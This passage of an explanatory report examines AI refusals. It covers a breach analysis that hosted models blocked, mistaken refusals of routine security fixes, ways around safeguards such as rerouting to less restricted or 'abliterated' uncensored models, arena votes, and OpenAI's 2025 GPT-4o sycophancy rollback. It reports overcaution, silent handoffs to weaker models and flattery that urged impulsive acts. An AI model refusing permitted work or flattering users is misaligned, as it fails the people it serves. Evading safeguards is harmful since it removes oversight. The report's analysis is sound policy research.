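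Anthropic's program then covered its Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable, so verification could have helped with only one of the two models that reportedly blocked the analysis. The program also required customers to let Anthropic retain their data, so Hugging Face would have had to let another company keep a log containing stolen credentials. Hugging Face might well have chosen GLM-5.2 even if it had been a member.

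### Living with the refusals

In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for easy security improvements in their own product. It found an oversight that needed a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. Anthropic's rules allow everyone to patch known issues without verification, so by this account the refusal was a mistake.

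The engineer was just as angry about the remedy, which meant waiting days for a decision, showing an ID or passport, and giving up any exemption from data retention. The engineer wrote: "You know who don't need to ask for approval? Criminals." Anthropic's two-day target is shorter than the wait the post suggests, but verification is still a lot to ask of someone who wants to change one line of their own code. This is one person's account of one blocked task, and the safeguard may have reacted to something the post leaves out.

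Other professionals are more patient. Jeff Crume, an engineer at IBM, which sells security services, considers safeguards part of the job, even if they slow things down.

Cisco Talos calls the time lost to refusals a "safety penalty" and recommends that security teams start by auditing how often their models refuse. Teams can then choose among several remedies, such as running a model privately, sharing one with other organizations in their industry, or automatically sending refused requests to a less restricted model that they control. Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in how companies organize their defenses, but counting refusals is sensible and takes little effort.

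Counting refusals alone could mislead, though, because the count would include correct refusals and miss cases where the defender gets a weaker answer without noticing. Soni and Singh report that Claude Fable 5 passed cybersecurity questions to an older model, and the count might record those replies as successes. A more useful record would include the task, whether the person was entitled to do it, and how long the workaround took.

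If an intruder takes over an analyst's account, automatic rerouting sends every request that the main model rightly refuses to a model that will answer it. Rerouting also makes developers less likely to hear about mistaken refusals. OpenAI asks approved customers who meet an unexpected block to send in the exact message, the model, the time and a short description of the task. These reports would be an unusually clear signal for oversight, since OpenAI already knows who these customers are and what they are allowed to do. But an analyst whose request was sent to another model without notice may not know there is anything to report.

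### Should defenders get models without restrictions?

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, went further than the company's disclosure, writing in a post on X quoted by Soni and Singh that defenders everywhere need "more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones". The breach offers some support for this, because an open-weight model did the work after the hosted ones refused. No vetting program is likely to reach everyone who has a system to defend. But attackers can download an open model as easily as defenders can, and Hugging Face has a commercial interest in such models because it makes money hosting them.

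Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting researcher at King's College London, argued that restricting defenders while attackers can still get capable models "creates an asymmetric disadvantage". He expects the gap to widen as open-weight models improve. Campbell and colleagues make much the same case, as does Cisco Talos. The threat is real. Fortune reported that the security company Sysdig had that month documented what it considered the first fully autonomous ransomware attack.

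The Hugging Face breach is an imperfect example of this asymmetry. The company suspected that the intruder was using either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one, but the intruder turned out to be a leading US developer's own models in a test. The defenders could also use an open-weight model, because Hugging Face has the hardware and staff to run one at short notice. Most organizations would find that harder. The disadvantage Olejnik describes falls mainly on defenders who can neither get verified in time nor run a capable model of their own.

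How serious the problem is depends on how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones. If the gap is large, safeguards keep the best tools from most attackers and give verified defenders an advantage. But attackers lose little by using an open-weight model that has nearly caught up, and the safeguards then mostly inconvenience honest users. Soni and Singh describe GLM-5.2 as nearly rivaling OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at coding and agent tasks, which supports Olejnik's side of the argument.

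Some analysts accept that the safeguards hamper defenders but don't want companies to remove them. Shrenik Kothari, of the investment bank Baird, told Reuters that developers should replace a single refusal policy for everyone with "controlled capability allocation", which gives different customers different capabilities. The breach also supports this view, because it began with models whose safeguards OpenAI had lowered.

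Developers also have political reasons for caution. In June 2026, according to CyberScoop, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 after reports that researchers had jailbroken it within days of its release, and Anthropic shut the model off for all users. The government later lifted the restrictions. A company that has just been through this would probably rather block too many defenders than allow another jailbreak.

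Controlled access has the strongest case of these proposals, because attackers and defenders type the same words and only checks that attackers struggle to pass can separate them. Its weakness is that it also leaves out some defenders, 392 of the 980 in the invented example, who could run an open-weight model on their own computers without proving their identity.

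## Models with the refusals removed

Running an open-weight model privately, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2, avoids the filters on hosted services, but the model itself may still refuse. To avoid that too, people can download an uncensored model, which is an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it rarely refuses. The alteration lasts across conversations and is included in every copy of the file, whereas a jailbreak affects only the conversation where someone uses it, and the developer of a hosted model can later block it.

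Most of these models are on Hugging Face's public site, and the most common name for them is "abliterated". WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR, counted more than 6,000 models with that label on the site in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Guézennec's *IA sans censure (abliterated)* (2026) put the number at 8,159 by September.

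### Who makes them and who copies them

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) is the most detailed map of this supply. Garcia, May and colleagues at 10a Labs, an AI security company, searched Hugging Face for repositories (folders that usually hold one model each) published between January 2024 and early March 2026. They used GPT-5 to sort 17,727 candidates and identified 3,471 uncensored originals and 8,164 compressed copies, which run on ordinary computers.

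The people who alter models and the people who copy them are mostly different. At least 1,055 accounts made originals and at least 1,011 published copies, but only 24% of the makers did both. Most makers (61%) published a single model. Copying is far more concentrated, with three accounts publishing 52% of the copies. The largest takes requests from the public and has automated much of the work.

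Making the originals also became easier in late 2025, when a free tool automated the job. Producers published about 89 a month before then and about 338 a month afterwards.

Businesses also fund or release these models. Venice.ai, which sells access to 144 models, including mainstream ones, paid a well-known maker for an uncensored model, and hobbyists then published 73 copies of it. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) reports that the startup Abliteration released an altered version of GLM-5.3, apparently for developers annoyed by the safeguards on models such as Claude Fable 5. The altered model still won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. No US federal policy requires developers to build in specific safeguards, and the government's voluntary pre-release checks don't cover open models.

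### If the original disappears

Garcia and colleagues argue that copying makes these models very hard to withdraw. Each original has an average of 2.4 copies in other people's accounts, sometimes on other sites, which remain if the original is deleted. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, found that a third of those it identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms.

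The number of copies per original varies widely. One maker's 192 originals led to roughly 1,800 copies, an average of more than nine each. Without that maker, the overall average falls to about 1.9, and some originals may have no copies.

Garcia and colleagues also didn't track deleted originals to see whether copies survived. The largest account they describe vanishing from Hugging Face belonged to a copier and had published 936 of the 8,164 copies. They write that those models persist elsewhere but don't report checking. Their argument is still sound in principle, since anyone who has downloaded a file can upload it again. But if three accounts make half the copies, a site could make uncensored models noticeably harder to find by acting against a few copiers.

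Hugging Face has done little so far to remove uncensored models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the company removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while thousands of other uncensored models stayed up.

### Three counts that measure different things

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) reports another count, which ended in September 2025. The three totals look similar but come from different methods.

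| Study | How the researchers found models | Total | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | Searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and "roleplay" | 8,608 repositories | Tested 20 models |
| Lin and colleagues | Traced links between models and the data used to train them | 11,598 models | Tested 84 models, all uncensored |
| Garcia and colleagues | Searched for keywords, then had GPT-5 sort the results | 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies | No comparison with human judgments |

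Searching for "roleplay" will find some models that were trained to play characters but still refuse as often as any other. A keyword search also misses altered models with ordinary names.

Lin and colleagues avoided the second problem by starting with models and datasets they had already classified and using those to classify others. If a model's description said that its maker had trained it on a dataset full of harmful material, their program could infer that the model was uncensored, whatever its name. They also checked a random sample of 84 labels and found no mistakes. If more than about 3.5% of the labels had been wrong, the sample would probably have included at least one.

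But the count of 11,598 includes any model without proper safeguards, even some that never had any. The most downloaded model in the study, with more than 19 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, which its developer released without safeguards. Quoting 11,598 as the number of altered models is therefore an overstatement.

### How often do they comply?

Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. On average, the altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. (Garcia and colleagues cite 74.1% for the altered models, from an earlier draft of the paper.) GPT-5 judged the replies. In a sample of 300, it agreed with Sokhansanj 99.7% of the time on whether the model had complied.

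Sokhansanj favored large, recent models from different families rather than choosing the 20 at random, so the 80% may not hold for all 8,608 repositories. The test also used a broad definition of "unsafe". It included some requests because Chinese rules restrict them, such as one for a poem praising Taiwan's sovereignty, which would be unremarkable in many other countries. The main finding doesn't depend on these, because compliance with plainly harmful requests, such as one for a script for defrauding elderly people, also rose from almost nothing to more than 75%.

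Larger models were no more compliant than smaller ones, so someone with a modest computer can easily get a model that complies. The test recorded whether a model complied with a request, but not whether its instructions would work.

### What people build with them

Garcia and colleagues also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models. General chatbots made up 37%, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing tools another 16%. The language model that sorted them classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, but nobody measured its accuracy. The applications averaged only about seven stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark, so most probably have few users.

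New applications began to multiply in mid-2025, months before the tool that automated the alterations appeared. Garcia and colleagues link the growth to Ollama, a program that downloads and runs models with a single command. About 30% of the applications use one family of uncensored models, mainly because Ollama offers it by default. Convenience seems to have mattered more to developers than the number of models available.

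Outside GitHub, Lin and colleagues found 52 web services that used uncensored models for purposes such as erotic roleplay, storytelling and writing malicious code. One of them, Muah.AI, reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many paying $19.99 a month. On three underground forums, the researchers found 32 listings related to uncensored models, some of them by experienced users teaching newcomers.

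### Why downloads don't count people

Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads across the 8,608 repositories, not many more than the 38.4 million for one popular ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Models from five accounts made up 60.6% of the 43.1 million. The paper's abstract attributes this share to the top 5% of accounts, or about 65 accounts, but that can't be right because models from the top 20 alone made up 85.8%.

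Hugging Face doesn't publish how many people made these downloads. Someone who rents a new cloud computer every day may download the same model each time, and software can also inflate the totals. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, used Hugging Face's internal records and found programs that kept loading old models that hardly anyone used. They therefore counted at most one download per user per day, and for some analyses only downloads within a year of a model's release. Sokhansanj had to rely on the public totals.

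Downloads can also undercount users. If a programmer downloads a model on 30 different days, and a roleplay service downloads it once and offers it to 10,000 customers, Hugging Face records 31 downloads for 10,001 people. It also doesn't count copies that people pass to one another directly.

Counting repositories overstates the number of distinct models, because a model with nine compressed copies appears as ten repositories. In Sokhansanj's data, compressed versions made up 47.5% of the repositories but only 10.1% of the recorded downloads.

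None of these figures shows whether a refusal led anyone to an uncensored model. As with the teenagers who left Character.AI, researchers would need to follow people who had been refused and find out what they used next.

### Other reasons to run a model privately

One reason to use a private model is cost, since it has no fee per message and many uncensored models are small enough to run on a home computer. Another is confidentiality, which mattered to Hugging Face because its log contained stolen credentials. A lawyer or doctor might have similar concerns about client or patient files. Users also have more control over a private model, because no company can replace it overnight, as OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, and it works without an internet connection.

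But an unaltered open-weight model offers all of these advantages, so someone who deliberately picks the uncensored version presumably cares about refusals, whether or not a chatbot has just refused them. Others may not have chosen it, because it came with an application they installed.

Even people who deliberately choose an uncensored model may have reasons unrelated to a refused task. Guézennec, who trains people to use AI, asks Claude and an uncensored model the same question to show the class what safety training changes. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, a US counterterrorism research center, told NPR that police might use an altered model to simulate possible terrorist attacks.

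Some people remove refusals on principle. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for altering models, objects that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable. Weidmann argues that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently.

NPR describes a cybercrime forum user who asked how to get past a model's restrictions to make scam calls, and another user who recommended Weidmann's tool. Displacement would begin this way, but nobody knows whether the first user took the advice or made any calls.

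### What developers stop seeing

If the novelist moves from a hosted chatbot to a private model, the chatbot's developer stops getting logs, reports and ratings from her, and the private model's developer gets none either. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that people can use and alter open-weight models without the original developer's oversight.

When users switch to these models, developers lose sight of those doing harm, so they can't warn anyone or close an account. They also stop hearing from people whose harmless requests they were wrong to refuse, and who may have the most useful complaints.

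Switching to an uncensored model also removes far more restrictions than the one that annoyed the user. The novelist objected to one mistaken refusal, but her new model will rarely refuse anything, including requests she would want refused if someone else in her household made them. It may even encourage such requests. Hunter described altered models responding cheerfully to talk of building a bomb, and worried about the effect on someone with no other social contact.

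Researchers can still learn a little from what people leave in public. Garcia and colleagues found that descriptions of applications revealed more about use than the models' own pages did. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) describes a scan by an internet-monitoring company that found about 10,600 Ollama servers open to the public, around 1,500 of which answered test questions. The scan covered only exposed servers, most of them probably left open by mistake, so it offers little evidence about people who keep theirs private. It also couldn't show why anyone had set up a server.

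A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a model it hosts can change the model for everyone that day. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but can't make anyone switch to it.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro: leaving out the skill

Refusals are easy to remove because developers add them to a model that can already do the task. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning the task. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. Refusals had offered little protection in its predecessor, Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 helped with cyberattacks "without pushback" when British and US government institutes tested it.

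Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the model's training data and practice tasks but kept general coding skills. To measure the effect, the company also trained a version without these cuts and tested both on finding and exploiting software flaws. The uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

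The cuts lowered the share of tasks K3.1 Pro solved from 90.5% to 81%. K3 had solved only 33.3%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. The company said it aimed only to avoid releasing a model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so K3.1 Pro was ahead of it before the cuts and behind it afterward.

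Hacking overlaps with ordinary programming, which probably explains why the score didn't fall further. A model that is good at finding and fixing errors in code has learned much of what it needs to exploit them. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering training data seems to work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. They also say that developers can't easily give up coding ability because it is so useful for legitimate work.

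Removing K3.1 Pro's refusals wouldn't give it the training it missed, but someone with enough skill and computing power could add that training. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that filtering a model's initial training data resists this better than trying to erase knowledge afterwards, which others can reverse with fewer than 100 examples. Moonshot AI may not get the full benefit of filtering, because its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training added. Leaving material out of the added training probably didn't remove what K3 had already learned about hacking. The company's test compared two versions of its own model and didn't measure how much effort restoring the missing skill would take.

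Users will also experience this restriction differently from a refusal. A security team testing its own software may see K3.1 Pro try to exploit a flaw and fail, with no sign that Moonshot had limited its training. Rephrasing the request or proving who they are won't help. Both the team and an attacker can still switch to V4.1-Flash.

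## Choosing between models that refuse and models that answer

A security team whose request K3.1 Pro refuses can try V4.1-Flash, but outsiders rarely see which model people prefer after a refusal. One exception is a public arena, a website where visitors compare the replies of two chatbots and vote. Arena votes measure how strongly people favor an answer over a refusal, but not whether they would change the chatbot they use every day.

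### How an arena vote works

The best-known arena opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and now calls itself Arena. According to *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a visitor types a request and the site sends it to two models picked at random. The visitor sees both replies side by side and can vote for either one, call a tie or mark both as bad. The models' names appear only after the vote. If the novelist submits her murder scene and one model writes it while the other declines, she will probably vote for the first without knowing which company made it.

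The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. If one model's rating is *d* points above another's, its expected score against that model is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a tie as one half. Two models with equal ratings each expect 0.5, and a lead of 100 points raises the stronger model's expected score to 0.64. The site had collected more than 4.2 million votes by October 2025. AI companies quote its rankings when they launch models, so they have a commercial reason to avoid replies that voters dislike.

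### The penalty for refusing

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, measured how refusals fare in these votes. Pasch used 49,938 of the 57,477 comparisons, keeping only those in which the user had sent a single message. Pasch labeled 3,500 replies by hand, all from comparisons that contained phrases like "I cannot", and used them to train a program to label the rest. The program labeled 88% of replies correctly when tested on ones it hadn't seen in training.

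The labels separate ethical refusals from technical ones, which roughly correspond to the "should not" and "cannot" refusals described by von Recum and colleagues. A disclaimer is a reply that states a concern or limitation but attempts the task anyway.

| Reply | Share of replies | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
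| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Ethical refusals hardly ever beat a normal answer. Most of their few wins must have been against another refusal or a disclaimer. After adjusting for the models and for reply length and relevance, Pasch found that an ethical refusal reduced the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21.

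Pasch suggests that people accept a limitation more easily than a judgment of their intentions. That may be right, but the two kinds of refusal also follow different kinds of requests. When someone asks for today's gold price and one model says it has no live data, the other model may well have invented its figure, and a user who suspects this has less reason to vote for it. But when a novelist asks for a murder scene and one model refuses on ethical grounds, the other model's scene gives the novelist what they wanted.

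Users penalize warnings much less than refusals. A model that warned the novelist about violence and then wrote the scene would lose some votes to one that wrote it without a warning, but it would stay competitive.

Even a penalty this large per refusal has a small effect on a model's ranking, because refusals are rare. Pasch's adjusted figures imply that an ethical refusal lowers a model's expected score in that contest by about 0.35. A model that gives one in 2.7% of contests would lose about 0.009 on average, or roughly six Elo points. One that gives them in 10% of contests would lose about 24 points. The 53 models in Lisk's *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (2026) had ratings between 1,211 and 1,486, so a six-point loss matters only to companies competing closely for a place near the top.

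### When voters are more forgiving

Pasch also ran the requests that drew ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged 30% of them as sensitive. Refusals won 11% of the time on flagged requests and 7% on the rest. Leaving aside a small group of 41 requests flagged for hate, refusals won most often on requests about illegal activity (15%). They won least often on requests flagged for violence or sex (5% each), and the novelist's request belongs to one of those two categories.

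Pasch concludes that people accept a refusal more readily when the request is clearly inappropriate. The figures could also arise because both models are likely to refuse a request for help with a crime, which leaves no answer for users to prefer over a refusal. The share of ties rose from 38% on unflagged requests to 45% on flagged ones and 51% on those about illegal activity, which is consistent with more contests between two refusals. Pasch's comparison of flagged and unflagged requests doesn't adjust for what the other model did, so it can't separate the two explanations.

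OpenAI's tool didn't flag the remaining 70% of refused requests, which included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Many of these refusals were probably mistaken, but a developer's policy may prohibit things the tool doesn't look for, so 70% isn't the rate of mistaken refusals.

Longer and more relevant ethical refusals won more often. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a win rate 9 points higher, and the same increase in similarity to the request with one 1.6 points higher. For technical refusals, only similarity helped. Pasch seems to have calculated the standard deviation for length across all replies, most of them full answers, so one standard deviation is probably a lot of extra text for a refusal. Some of that text may also have been useful, since Pasch counted a reply as a refusal even if it offered alternatives. The benefit of length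 is consistent with the experiments on wording, where people liked a bare refusal least.

### What a vote leaves out

The person voting on an answer doesn't bear the harm it may do to others. When someone asks for a cruel message about a colleague, for example, only the person asking votes on the reply. *EvalTree* (2025) ranked 64 models separately on different kinds of arena request. In one group that contained many toxic requests, two small open models, Zephyr-7B-β and Alpaca 13B, ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Voters there tended to prefer a model that produced the toxic reply to one that declined. So while a vote is good evidence of what the person asking wanted, it is poor evidence of whether the model should have provided it.

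Some visitors may only be curious about which models will break their rules. They can submit a shocking request, vote for whichever model complies, and never use the reply, and their votes will look the same as those of a novelist who wants the content.

Arena visitors also differ from most chatbot users. Caoui describes them as a specialized group that includes researchers, engineers and early adopters. Coding and mathematics made up 21% of the English-language comparisons in Caoui's data, whereas their share of ChatGPT conversations overall fell from 12% to 5.1% between 2024 and 2025. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that voting is also optional, so the results depend on who votes. Someone who gets two refusals may close the page without voting.

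Some people vote too quickly to have read the replies. *RSI Arena* (2026), a small arena that ran for four days at a conference and online, checked whether voters had had time to read both answers and discarded the votes of people who mostly hadn't. Of 1,685 votes, 1,291 passed its checks. Haste probably distorts contests between two long answers more than those involving a refusal, because people can recognize a refusal at a glance.

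Pasch's decision to leave out longer conversations matters most for understanding workarounds, because the 13% of comparisons dropped are the ones where a user could have replied to a refusal. If a novelist explained that her scene was fiction, got the scene on the second attempt and voted for that model, her vote would not be in the results. The remaining votes record users' first reactions, before they have tried anything else.

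Scale AI runs an arena that is closer to normal use. Its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes occasionally asking people, during ordinary chats, to compare their current model's reply with one from another model chosen at random. This should reduce the number of people who are only testing the models, though voters still don't bear any harm that the replies cause to others.

### Newer votes

The models in Pasch's data are now old. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra as additions to one of its rankings in October 2026. But Arena releases only a fraction of its data, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, and outside researchers are working with much older votes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) used what was then the latest public release, about 136,000 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. *The Value of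 Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, published in November 2026, used votes from the same period and from the summer of 2024.

More recently, *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) also found that voters on LMArena usually mark refusals down, and that the reply they prefer is often a toxic one. The paper's method identifies what people prefer from their votes, without researchers having to guess in advance. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the harmful examples, models trained on the corrected votes scored 37% better on safety and no worse in general.

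This preference isn't universal. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared arena votes with two other collections of human ratings. Raters in the other collections favored less harmful replies, while arena voters showed roughly no preference. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that refusal made little difference in a collection of ratings from Anthropic. How much people penalize a refusal seems to depend on who they are, what they asked for and what the organizers told them to judge. Pasch's 8% describes visitors to one website and shouldn't be generalized to all chatbot users.

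The public votes also end in July 2025, a month before OpenAI adopted safe-completions, so they can't show how voters treat the partial answers that this method encourages. The fairly good results for disclaimers suggest that such answers would lose far fewer votes than refusals do.

### How strict models leave room for weaker ones

If people prefer an answer to a refusal, a weaker model could win users just by refusing less. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used LMArena votes to study how this would affect the market. They estimated a discrete choice model, which infers how much people value each option from their choices, assuming they pick the one they value most. It covers both whether users send a safe or a risky request and which AI model they expect to reply best, given that it might refuse.

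Kireyev and Vitorino estimate that proprietary models give better replies and have larger market shares, but also refuse more. This leaves risky requests open to weaker open-source models. They conclude that forcing every model to follow the same moderation policy could further concentrate the market in favor of proprietary models.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that a user values a model at

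*v* = *q* × (1 − *r*)

where *q* is the quality of its answers and *r* the chance that it refuses.

| Model | Quality | Chance of refusing a risky request | Value for a safe request | Value for a risky request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 10 | 60% | 10 | 4 |
| Open | 7 | 10% | 7 | 6.3 |

Users send their safe requests to the proprietary model and their risky ones to the open model. If 10% of requests are risky, the open model gets 10% of the market even though it is less capable at every task.

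Now suppose a regulator makes both models refuse 60% of risky requests. The proprietary model is still worth 4 for these requests, but the open one falls to 2.8. If the regulator sets the rate at 10% for both, the values are 9 and 6.3. The same factor now multiplies both qualities, so the better model, the proprietary one, is worth more at either rate, and the open model loses the only requests it had. Real users have varied tastes, so the shift would be less complete.

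The strictness of the common rule still matters for safety, because users can also change what they ask. Suppose the novelist would settle for a tamer scene that no model refuses, but values it half as much, so the proprietary model's version is worth 5 to her. At present she does better with the gory scene from the open model (6.3). Under the strict common rule, her best choice is the tame scene from the proprietary model. Under the lenient one, she sends the gory request to the proprietary model (9). Both rules concentrate the market, but only the strict one reduces risky requests. Kireyev and Vitorino map this tradeoff between concentration and safety, looking for policies where a regulator can't improve one without worsening the other.

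Their argument does not account for uncensored models. If the example included one with a quality of 6 and no refusals, the novelist would ignore it without the strict rule, because the open model is worth slightly more to her. Once the strict rule applied to the first two models, she would choose the uncensored model at 6 over the tame scene at 5. The rule would then have moved her risky request to the model with the fewest safeguards. A regulator can impose a policy on developers much more easily than on the thousands of people who alter and copy their models.

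The premise that proprietary models are stricter than open ones is also only partly true now. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) scored 14 models on 166 requests that usually lead to refusals. A higher score mostly meant fewer refusals, although in three categories, including suicide and self-harm, a refusal earned points. Hermes 4, an open model, came first with 57.1, but the proprietary Grok 4 was close behind with 51.3. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models scored about 5, lower than its proprietary GPT-5 at 11.3. Hermes 4's developers designed the test and had an interest in their model doing well, but that wouldn't explain the order of the other models. If a common policy raised standards to the level of the strictest model, Grok would have to change more than gpt-oss.

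A more basic problem is that arena users don't choose their models. The site picks two at random and hides their names. Kireyev and Vitorino can estimate which replies people like, but their market shares are predictions of what those people would do if they could choose freely. Voters also pay nothing and lose nothing by preferring a different model each time. The paper's public abstract gives the direction of the predicted effects but not their size, so a common policy might concentrate the market a lot or hardly at all.

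### What people do outside the arena

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) is a June 2026 survey of 1,999 US adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month. Zou works at the company Profound and recruited the participants through Prolific. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them, Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%.

Four in five users had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% regularly used different ones for different tasks. Those who did often preferred a particular assistant for a given task. Claude was the main choice for a third of coding tasks, nearly as many as ChatGPT, despite its small overall share. Zou also points out that an assistant becomes harder to leave as it accumulates a user's conversations, saved preferences and files. Users comparing models in an arena don't face these barriers to switching.

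Zou reports nothing about refusals, so the survey can't show how many people use a second assistant because the first one refused. The results for individual assistants give only hints. About 20% of users had tried Grok in the past month, but only 1.8% used it as their main assistant. If Grok's looser restrictions attract people, they seem to lead more of them to try it than to make it their main assistant, though Grok differs from its rivals in many other ways. Claude's strictness doesn't appear to have ruined its reputation. Of the people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trustworthiness, 59% put Claude higher, as did 66% of those who ranked both Claude and Gemini.

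A person may also take a sensitive request elsewhere for privacy. When choosing between hypothetical subscriptions, Zou's participants valued keeping human reviewers out of their conversations at about $11 a month, and at about $15 when the task was highly sensitive. People often wouldn't want a stranger to read the requests that chatbots are most likely to refuse, so it would be easy to confuse a desire for privacy with a desire to avoid refusals.

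Lisk's study at New York University drew on records of actual use from OpenRouter, which lets programmers reach many companies' models through a single connection, so switching takes little technical effort. Lisk collected weekly figures from August 2025 to February 2026, combined the models into 20 products by company and tier, and estimated how demand for one product responds to the price of another. Substitution was about 15 times as strong within the open and proprietary groups as between them. When a product's price rose by 10%, use of another product in the same group rose by about 1.3% on average, while use of a product in the other group rose by less than 0.1%.

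The gap between the groups is more believable than any exact ratio. Lisk's robustness checks gave a ratio of 13.4 under the same assumptions. The ratio also depends on Lisk's guess that half of AI use happens outside OpenRouter. At 60%, it rose to 52, and at two-thirds the estimates stopped making sense.

This may not contradict the idea that refusals push people from proprietary models to open ones, because price and refusals affect users differently. A programmer whose model becomes 10% more expensive can pay a little more and carry on, but paying more won't get a model to do a task it has refused. A price rise also affects every request, while refusals affect only some. Still, Lisk's result suggests that if the novelist uses a proprietary chatbot, she would most naturally turn to another proprietary one. In the example, that would be a second model of similar quality with looser rules,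 and she might never try the open model.

### A few requests or many users?

Many users run into refusals, but only on a small part of what they ask. In the British survey by Grosse and Ebert, 42% of the people who answered the question had met a refusal at some point. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined two public collections of chats and found that refusals made up about 2.5% of replies in one and under 1% in the other. Refusals were no more common before a complaint than before other kinds of feedback, and users complained mainly about poor answers.

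For such users, taking a refused request to another chatbot makes more sense than switching entirely. If a person sends 200 requests a month and a chatbot refuses two, they can open a second chatbot for those two in a minute without giving up the first one's record of the other 198. The 43% who already divide their tasks between assistants have a second one ready.

These few requests can still affect traffic to the models that receive them. Open models handled about 25% of the text in Lisk's data and proprietary models 75%. Suppose 3% of requests to proprietary models are risky, the models refuse half of them, and all the refused requests go to open models. The proprietary models lose 1.5% of their traffic, but traffic to the open models grows by 4.5% because they started with only a third as much. Kireyev and Vitorino describe this effect, but here it is too small to show up in anyone's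 choice of main assistant.

People whose main use is the thing a model refuses, however, have little reason to keep the stricter service, because it blocks so much of their work. A roleplayer on Character.AI might trigger the filter several times an hour, and Hugging Face couldn't analyze its log until it found a model that would process it. These users are a minority, but a novelist who writes only crime fiction could easily be one of them.

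A developer watching its total traffic would see almost none of this. It could lose nearly all its requests for violent fiction without losing users, if the same writers kept using its model for emails and recipes.

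## Ratings as a training signal: ChatGPT's 2025 rollback

Developers can learn little about refusals from total traffic, but most chatbots also have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and developers can train their next model on these ratings. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days.

OpenAI rolled back the update because it made ChatGPT flatter people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, behavior that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI reported no change in what ChatGPT refused, but the case matters for refusals because a rating records only whether a reply pleased the user. Ratings therefore reward flattery and answers the chatbot should have withheld, but seldom reward correct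 refusals.

### How the ratings entered training

In post-training, OpenAI scores a model's replies with several reward signals. These measure whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much weight each signal gets.

The April update added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

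An example with invented scores shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while user ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on user ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

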